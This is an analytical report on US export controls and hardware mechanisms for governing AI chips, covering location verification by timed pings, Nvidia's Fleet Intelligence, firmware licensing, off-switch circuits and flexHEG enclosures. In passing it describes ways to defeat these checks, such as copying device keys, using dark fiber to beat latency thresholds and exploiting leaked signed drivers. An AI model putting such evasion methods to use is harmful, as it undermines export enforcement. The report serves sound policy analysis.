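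In a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. The rule also restored license requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to clear chips from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized if the designer or its parent is in a country that needs a license. The Korean trade press reported that BIS had sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described fears that the cutback would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

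TSMC reportedly paused shipments of 16- and 14-nanometer chips to Chinese designers less than a week after the US export rules, because a fab can no longer assume that a customer's stated specifications are right (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). If the report is accurate, the US rules changed what a Taiwanese company ships, though much of what the pause held up had nothing to do with AI. The nodes are a decade old, and the pause threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

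Under the April extension, a designer that relies on authorized status must apply for approved status by December 31, 2026. It keeps its authorized status for only 180 days after applying, so any designer BIS has not approved by mid-2027 will lose the easier treatment. BIS expected the extra time to allow about 20 more designers to be approved.

### A name and a number

The Sophgo case is the best argument for putting duties on foundries. An order to the designer would have achieved nothing, because a company that lies about its customer would not build a reliable location check either. TSMC had possession of the wafers and a great deal to lose. Even so, TSMC has warned that it cannot guarantee that its chips stay out of China, because it knows little about what happens to them after delivery.

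The due-diligence rule, though, covers who is ordering a chip and how large the chip is, not whether its governance features work. TSMC could comply while making a GPU whose location check did nothing, since a broken security circuit may contain as many transistors as a working one. The rule is also lightest on Nvidia, whose chips matter most to a mandate, because Nvidia is an approved designer. A foundry that has trouble estimating performance from a design file would have even more trouble judging whether a security circuit could withstand a skilled attacker.

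The quarterly reports have the same gap, because foundries don't have to file them for approved designers. The reports include quantities, which could help expose overproduction, but BIS gets no regular count of Nvidia's chips this way. It has reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packaging firms that raise security concerns, so it has at least considered closing part of the gap.

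Commerce could also adapt the approved list to a governance mandate. It already considers whether an applicant can guard against misuse and diversion, and whether its officials need to visit the site first. It could also require an approved designer's AI chips to carry a certified governance feature, and require a license whenever a foundry shipped AI chips for anyone else. TSMC would only have to look up the designer's name, which it already does. Certification would be harder, because somebody would still have to test the feature and compare the finished chips with the approved design.

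### Chips that never leave China

None of this would put a governance feature into a processor that Huawei designs and a Chinese foundry makes. Huawei is already on the Entity List, so the United States has little left to withhold if Huawei ignores an order. TSMC complies because it wants American machines and customers. A Chinese foundry that makes advanced chips for Huawei has already lost much of its access to both, and it answers to the Chinese government.

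The foreign direct product rule might still legally cover such a chip if the foundry used American equipment. But BIS would receive no reports from the foundry and could not inspect it, so the rule would have little effect inside China. The remaining way for the United States to exert influence is to restrict the supply of equipment. In December 2024 BIS created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines and restricted high-bandwidth memory to impair China's ability to make advanced chips. Those controls can reduce how many processors China produces, but they can't add a location check to any of them.

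## Location checks that a designer can add alone

Nvidia could add a location check to many of the GPUs it has already sold without TSMC's help. Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is at or near its declared location. The method with the most support among researchers relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

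### Timing a signed reply

The servers that send these messages, known as landmarks, would sit in data centers around the world, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A single check, or ping, has four steps:

1. The landmark picks a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends the signature back.
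3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and confirms that the signature matches the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Each challenge has to be new because an owner could otherwise record a chip's old replies and play them back from a computer in the right country. The signature ties the reply to one chip, so a computer in Malaysia can't answer for a chip in China. It would have to forward the challenge to China and wait for the signature, which would increase the measured response time.

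The distance limit follows from the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the signal has covered at most *c·t*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. It had to go out and come back, so the distance *d* between landmark and chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *c·t*/2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the maximum distance between the chip and the landmark server. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, and light needs 2 × 2,600 / 300,000 seconds, or about 17 milliseconds, to get there and back. A chip in Shenzhen can't answer a landmark in Singapore any faster than that, whatever its owner does to the network. If a GPU registered to a Malaysian company answers in 8 milliseconds, it is within 1,200 km of Singapore and so is not in Shenzhen.

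An owner can slow a reply down but can't speed it up past the limit, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a bad connection. This is good enough for honest owners who want to show that their chips are not in China, but much less useful for finding a hidden chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats these as separate problems. It judges that a check to rule out restricted countries is probably worth adding as soon as possible, while locating any chip anywhere still has several unsolved difficulties.

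### How network delay loosens the estimate

Real replies take longer than the speed-of-light minimum. Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so even a straight cable between Singapore and Shenzhen would need about 26 milliseconds for the round trip. Cables also bend around coastlines, and routers and congestion add delay. The chip needs time to sign too, and a signing time of 5 milliseconds adds 750 km to the distance estimate. An operator who knows that the chip needs at least time *s* to sign could use the tighter limit *c*(*t* − *s*)/2. That is only safe while the key stays inside the chip, since a faster computer with a copy of the key would sign sooner.

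Using more landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around one landmark and the chip must be inside all the circles. IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart reliably. For export controls, this imprecision matters mainly near borders. Hanoi is within 150 km of China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city in under a millisecond to prove which country it was in.

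Judging distance by typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light gives tighter estimates but allows cheating. IAPS warns that a well-equipped owner could use dark fiber, spare cable that carries no public traffic and so avoids the usual congestion and detours. Suppose ordinary replies from Shenzhen take 45 milliseconds and the operator accepts anything under 35 as proof that a chip is elsewhere. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct private cable could reply in a little over 26 milliseconds and pass. It could never pass a 17-millisecond threshold based on the speed of light, but some honest owners on slow connections would fail that check too, and somebody would have to look into each failure.

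### Why the fab has no new task

A chip can take part in this exchange if it has a device key that its owner can't read and a root of trust that keeps unauthorized firmware away from that key. The H100 has both, and the server around it already has a network connection. The check also needs firmware or software that accepts a challenge, has it signed and sends it back, which Nvidia can write, sign and distribute as an update. The chip layout that the fab prints stays the same. The test site must have loaded the device key properly, but that step is needed with or without a location check.

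Other ways of locating a chip would not leave the hardware alone. IAPS compared three:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | Cheap to fake, and signals may not reach indoors | A satellite receiver in the chip or server |
| Nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi | 50–500 m in most cities | Depends on insecure public systems | Typically at least an antenna on the die |
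| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Coarse, and needs many landmarks | Probably none |

Faking a GPS signal can cost as little as about $200. Putting an antenna on the die would need a new layout and a new tape-out, so a rule requiring one would involve the foundry and would not cover chips already in use. Timing is the least precise of the three methods, but it is the hardest to fake and the only one that probably needs no new parts.

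Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, as landmarks. This is good evidence that a chip designed before anyone had proposed the Chip Security Act can support location checks with its existing circuits, but it doesn't show how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

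Transformer also reports that some critics of the bill's original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. One IAPS estimate put the work at as little as six months. The critics would be right if the location check required a new circuit, but a timed ping doesn't require one.

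The cost estimates differ. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, would reduce the cost. Even $12.5 million is less than a hundredth of what Nvidia prepaid Amkor for packaging and testing, so cost is not much of an obstacle for the designer.

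### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's own location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia presented in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring power use, heat and faults across large numbers of GPUs. The Standard reported that the check uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and can indicate which country a chip is in.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine, and it streams measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read data but can't change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects. On supported GPUs the agent also collects a signed attestation, daily or on demand, which an Nvidia server checks. A daily check is probably enough to catch a move, since nobody can ship a rack of GPUs from Malaysia to China, use it and bring it back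 overnight.

The tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Its installation guide, Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, confirms that the tool runs on Hopper GPUs without attestation. Those include the H100, which vendors at a Shenzhen market were openly selling in 2025. An H100 can sign an attestation report, so the missing support seems to be a limit of the tool more than of the chip. The guide says the tool's attestation is for machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, which may explain why it doesn't cover Hopper.

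How Fleet Intelligence works out a location is less clear. Attestation alone does not include the GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server telemetry and communications delay, but Nvidia's technical introduction does not describe a timed challenge. The agent runs on the customer's machine, so a dishonest customer could run an altered copy that reported a false address, but could not forge the GPU's signature. The location is therefore as trustworthy as the signature only if the GPU itself has to sign a fresh challenge and its response is timed.

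### A condition of sale

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-U.S. neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that staff would keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that products were still where they should be. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia's announcement did not include a start date, a list of chips, or the consequences for a company that refused.

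No law required Nvidia to do this, although Congress was close to adding the Chip Security Act to the defense bill. Nvidia is relying on its position as a seller, which is enough for many buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He called the new American controls "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval for GPUs. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that Nvidia was already making cloud providers in the region join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

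Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, which imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. A shell company could install the agent, pass every check for a month and then unplug the machines. Nvidia would at least know that the GPUs had stopped reporting, whereas at present it might learn nothing until investigators or journalists uncovered the scheme. The tool also currently covers few chips relative to the scale of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

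Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government needed to work together (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### Ten million scenarios

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared timed pings with the alternatives. They considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network surroundings and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

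The researchers compared the two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET also expects pings to scale better as the number of chips grows, which makes sense because a landmark can ping thousands of GPUs in the time an inspector takes to reach one data center. But only an inspector can open a rack and look inside, so CSET recommends pings as the main system and inspections to follow up on leads.

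CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also warns that the system has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention, including its coarse accuracy and its inability to show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips pass every ping because they are still where their owner declared them. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, adds that an adversary with enough money and skill could fake an approved location.

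Under the recommendations, BIS would at first let each company choose any method that met the criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would close a gap that smugglers exploit now, because a GPU often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each can lose track of it.

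CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS, rather than the designer, run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't fit this advice, because Nvidia runs the cloud service itself, and every diverted GPU it found could raise awkward questions about who had sold it. Moving the servers to a third party would solve only part of the problem, because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The third party would still depend on Nvidia to write the reply function honestly and keep it working, so for this feature outsiders need to check the designer more than any other company.

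### "Potentially infeasible"

The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined TechNet and other industry bodies in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any law was passed. In March 2026 the association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

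Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

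Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and was recalling a conversation. Nvidia's later announcement is stronger evidence. The magazine published the interview on November 12, and 18 days later Nvidia announced that it would make foreign neoclouds use its location tool. A company doesn't usually make customers install something it considers infeasible. The "untested" objection is stronger, because the H100 demonstration and the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence show that the software runs, but not what happens when thousands of owners have a strong reason to defeat it.

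Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking at scale would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation. CSET concedes that location doesn't show who is using a chip. The infrastructure objection is weaker, because the system needs only a few hundred servers, and the landmarks can be in friendly countries, since a chip in Shenzhen would fail a test in Singapore without any landmark in China.

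### Backdoors and offline chips

Nvidia's security objection is mostly to kill switches. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," since these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That overstates the bill, which neither requires nor forbids them. A better reply is that a timed ping needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The chip signs a random number and reveals nothing about the data it is processing.

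Some risk remains, because any program that accepts messages from outside can contain mistakes, and a central list of where every advanced GPU is would be a target for spies. Nvidia has published the agent's code, which helps with the mistakes but doesn't protect the list. According to Transformer, Nvidia also worries that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to other suppliers such as Huawei. It has already accepted some of that risk by imposing Fleet Intelligence on its foreign neocloud customers.

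Chips that never go online are harder to check. Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, often for good security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits instead, as one of several permitted methods. Audits work if the chips' owner cooperates. But landmarks will also get no response from a smuggled GPU in China, a broken GPU, or one that is still in its box. A missing response is a useful lead only if somebody knows which chips should respond, which is why both IAPS and CSET want central records of where chips should be.

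A stricter design would make the chip stop working if it failed to answer a location check. IAPS mentions this option, but it would limit the chip's use rather than just report its location, and the bill does not direct Commerce to require such a limit.

### Copied keys and physical fingerprints

The timing protocol can locate a GPU only if its device key exists nowhere else. If a smuggler extracts the keys from a shipment of GPUs, a cheap computer in Malaysia can hold all of them and answer every ping promptly while the GPUs run in China. The landmark would then correctly measure the distance to that computer rather than to the GPUs. Extracting the keys takes physical access and skill, but the record of other security chips suggests that determined attackers sometimes succeed.

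Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by the small natural differences between chips instead of by its key. In their 2026 proof of concept, Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Their abstract describes the trials only as "small-scale tests" and doesn't give the number of GPUs, so the result shows that the idea can work but provides little evidence of how well it would work on a fleet.

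A fingerprinting method that works on a few GPUs may fail on many. Suppose it mistook one GPU for another once in every thousand comparisons. A test on ten GPUs probably wouldn't reveal the problem, but a smuggler with 1,000 GPUs to choose from could expect to find about one that passed for any given missing chip. The fingerprint also has to survive years of heat and wear, and measuring it has to be quick enough, or separate enough from the timed part, that it doesn't blur the distance estimate. Finally, it is harder to catch an owner who sends the landmark a recording or simulation of the expected fingerprint than to re-identify a GPU whose owner is cooperating.

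If the method overcame these problems and made fingerprint checks reliable, a smuggler would have to leave a real and very similar GPU behind for each one taken. Without such a check, a computer full of stolen keys can stand in for thousands of GPUs.

Fingerprints would also reduce the dependence on key loading, because they come from a chip's natural variations. Someone would have to record them before the chip reaches an owner who might cheat. Nvidia could measure finished boards itself or pay the packaging and test house to take the fingerprints during final test. A dishonest employee at the test house could record the wrong fingerprint, but the fab would still not have to do anything new.

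## Usage limits and when they need new silicon

A chip that reaches a usage limit slows down or stops on its own, whereas a chip that fails a location check keeps working until somebody investigates.

A smuggler can beat a usage limit just by making the chip run in private, whereas beating a location check means continually sending convincing signatures to a server that somebody else runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore accept a tamper-evident enclosure for features that only verify how people use a chip, but for features that restrict future use they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder can get around the limit. Mistakes are also more serious with usage limits, because a faulty limit can halt an honest customer's data center, while a faulty location check causes a false alarm.

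The Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, but researchers have worked out several designs for usage limits. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so these designs let the chip run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, an arrangement known as a deadman's switch.

### A license for a set number of clock cycles

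The simplest design is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an unused license from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a version that needs nothing but new firmware. The license is a small signed file containing a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip uses it as follows:

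1. After starting up and checking its firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a license.
2. It accepts the license only if the ID matches, the license number is higher than any it has used before, and the regulator's signature is valid. Otherwise it requests a license and does no other work.
3. It permanently records the license number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it stops and goes back to step 1.

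The regulator's public key is inside the firmware, which Nvidia signs, so an owner can't substitute a different key. Owners could request licenses by email and carry them by hand into an air-gapped data center. Petrie would have a regulator approve the licenses, because a chip company might grant one to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

The chip needs to reject unsigned or outdated firmware, and it needs some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has both, but the memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for recording licenses. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would allow one license every 18 days over five years. A chip with no spare bits could instead send the regulator a random number at every start and wait for a signed reply, though then it couldn't restart without the regulator.

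Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. TSMC would not have to change anything. Whoever prepares new chips for sale would load the new firmware and set the fuses so that older firmware could no longer run.

The same update could reach chips already sold, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Attestation would show who had complied. These measures should work on a cloud company that wants next year's GPUs, but would not work on a smuggler in Shenzhen who never expects to deal with Nvidia directly.

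Petrie accepts that someone with physical access to a chip could defeat the system, but thinks the attack might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The system could also fail if Nvidia signs a firmware release with a security flaw, because any chip whose fuses still permit that release can run it indefinitely. Something very similar happened to Nvidia in 2021.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

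In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. Mining Ethereum meant guessing repeatedly at a numerical puzzle, and a card's hash rate is its guessing speed. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported Nvidia's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limit.

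The card went on sale on February 25, and the limit had failed by mid-March. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that Nvidia had accidentally released a development driver without the full limiter. The cards accepted it because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. The limit still had some effect because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux, and some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked.

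Nvidia could fix only the cards it had yet to sell. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s required a newer driver. AnandTech guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two on each new chip so that it would reject older firmware. If so, the repair needed a step on the production line but no new circuits. Later that month, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labeling them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. It did not change cards already sold, and PC Gamer suggested in *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* that doing so might have caused legal trouble.

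The improved limiter lasted longer. The mining software company NiceHash restored LHR cards to 70% of full speed in August 2021 and to 100% in May 2022 (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's speed rose from 77 to about 109 million guesses per second (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed later in May. In October, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, Nvidia reportedly removed the limiter from its drivers without mentioning it in the release notes (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022).

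Nvidia designed, shipped, broke, repaired and removed a usage limit within about 20 months. Every failure was in software, and control of the fab would not have prevented any of them. Offline licensing doesn't require the chip to recognize what its owner is computing, so Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler than the mining limiter.

An accident like the one in March could still happen with offline licensing. If a signed firmware build left out the license check, any chip that accepted it could run without a license. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license state the oldest firmware version it permits, but firmware without the check would never read the license. The October removal raises a different problem for a mandate, because a company that can impose a limit with one signed file can remove it the same way. A regulator would therefore have to monitor what Nvidia signs.

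### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the usage limit from firmware into circuits. The design scatters thousands of "security blocks" across the die, each controlling a small operation that the chip can't do without, such as steering data left or right. Each block keeps its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and, once topped up, falls by one with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

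To renew its allowance, a block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to whoever can authorize use. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature. As with a location ping, using a new number each time prevents old replies from being reused.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, so a block has just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit once engineers add defenses against power analysis and voltage glitches, two common ways to attack security circuits. But ten thousand blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

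The defense relies on repetition, because an attacker must bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of ruining the chip, the chance of getting through 1,000 blocks is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that every block is a separate obstacle, but a mistake in the block's design would be shared by all the copies. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

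In the main design, the authorizer's public key is part of the circuit pattern. The block stores no secret, so a thief has nothing to extract and the test house has nothing to load. This removes the risk of a leak on the test floor, but it makes it more important to protect the masks. If someone altered a mask so that the blocks also accepted a second public key, the owner of that key could license the chips too, and genuine licenses would still work. Some of the alternative blocks rely on stored secrets, which someone would have to load safely.

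Nvidia would have to design the blocks into a new chip, as it already does with circuit blocks from other companies. TSMC could make them with its existing processes. Adding them would complicate the layout, and an error could stop legitimate customers from using their chips. Owners with air-gapped data centers might also object to letting out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data for each renewal, because the data could hide a leak. Chips already sold could never have the blocks, and Petrie notes that new accelerators take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old ones.

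### A second processor inside a sealed enclosure

An off-switch responds only to whether the chip has a license. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could also enforce rules about what the chip is used for, such as a cap on the computing power that goes into training one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed the system mainly for agreements between governments that don't trust each other. The system consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

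The guarantee processor is a small computer that ideally sits between the AI chip and everything else, so that all data and instructions pass through it. It can sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details, or block work that breaks a rule. To recheck the output of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 1/192 of the GPU's power. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, which might need signatures from several governments. The processor would stop the chip if the owner skipped a required update, which might come every three months.

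The enclosure protects both chips. Its wall contains a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts it, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the machine is unplugged. If the sensors detect a break-in, the system wipes its secret keys and, in stricter versions, destroys the AI chip. It could do this by blowing thousands of tiny fuses spread across the die, which engineers would have to design into the AI chip from the start. It could also send a surge of voltage from capacitors, which engineers could add around an existing chip.

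The enclosure must also let heat out, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200 chip. Larger enclosures, around a server tray or a whole rack, would be quicker to develop, but technicians couldn't open them for repairs without weakening the security. The joints inside the package need protection too. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who can't alter the AI chip itself may find weak points where it connects to its memory or to the base beneath both, and could take the package apart and reassemble it.

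Who would have to build the enclosure depends largely on its size. A packaging company such as Amkor, or TSMC, would probably build one that fits around a single chip. A server maker could build one for a tray or rack.

The guarantee processor offers more choice. Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put it:

- *On the AI chip's own die.* This gives the best security. The same masks print both circuits, so nobody can divert chips before the guarantee processor goes in. It also needs the chip designer's full cooperation and a new chip.
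- *In a replaceable part, such as the network card.* Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, so another company could supply a version with a guarantee processor. It would be easier for an attacker to detach, which makes the enclosure more important.
- *In firmware on processors that the GPU already has.* Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores. This is the fastest route and would reach existing chips, but outsiders would struggle to check firmware running on a secret design.

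Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the integrated version to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If Nvidia and its competitors started now, flexHEG chips would displace the rest between mid-2030 and late 2034. The proposal's target for large-scale deployment was 2027, which now looks out of reach for any version that needs new silicon. A basic tamper-evident enclosure for existing machines might take one to three years.

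Putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip would also reduce dependence on TSMC. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that tightening security on an AI chip may mean delaying the whole chip or changing its supply chain, which no chip company wants to do. A separate chip avoids this. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. A government that distrusted one foundry could leave GPU production where it was and buy only a small chip elsewhere. But this works only if the enclosure prevents the GPU from exchanging data except through the guarantee processor.

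### What a 2026 review found ready

Ansari reviewed the research on 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. Off-switch circuits, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing were all rated as requiring R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term.

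Ansari does not rate offline licensing in firmware separately. The closest entry covers chips that slow down or stop when their authorization expires. Ansari rates this as near-term if it builds on security features already on sale, and as needing R&D if it must withstand a hostile government. That split seems about right for Petrie's firmware design, which uses existing parts and has the same weakness against physical attack. Ansari also cites a RAND report that compares a licensing scheme for GPUs to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already unlocks chip features for a fee.

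Ansari rates remote disablement as technically requiring R&D but politically speculative, because few countries would accept chips that another government could switch off.

### Built as drawn

Nvidia could specify any of these limits without asking TSMC. The designs differ in how much of the result Nvidia makes itself.

| | Offline licensing in firmware | Off-switch circuits | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
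| Where the limit is | Firmware, with existing fuses | Circuits across the die | A guarantee processor, its firmware and an enclosure |
| Who must build it | The chip designer | The designer and the foundry | The designer or another chip supplier, a foundry, and a packaging firm or server maker |
| Time needed | 3 to 12 months | Years, for a new chip generation | 1 to 3 years for a basic enclosure, 3.7 to 7.9 for integrated chips to displace older ones |
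| Chips already sold | Yes, if the owner installs the update | No | Only with added parts or new firmware |
| Whose work an outsider must trust | The designer, and whoever loads keys and sets fuses | Also the mask maker and the foundry | Also the makers of the guarantee processor and the enclosure |

An outsider can check a firmware limit without visiting a factory. Nvidia can show its code to an auditor, who can use a chip's attestation to check whether it runs that code, provided the chip and its key are genuine. Attestation can't verify a circuit or an enclosure. An enclosure's mesh might look perfect from outside even if nobody had connected it to the alarm.

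Nvidia could still test a finished GPU simply by withholding its license and checking whether it stopped. This would catch a missing or broken limit, but not a hidden bypass that worked only when triggered. Finding altered circuits is much harder. Ansari considers this kind of tampering the more serious threat from a hostile government. Breaking into chips one at a time doesn't scale, but a change at the foundry or packaging plant could affect an entire production run.

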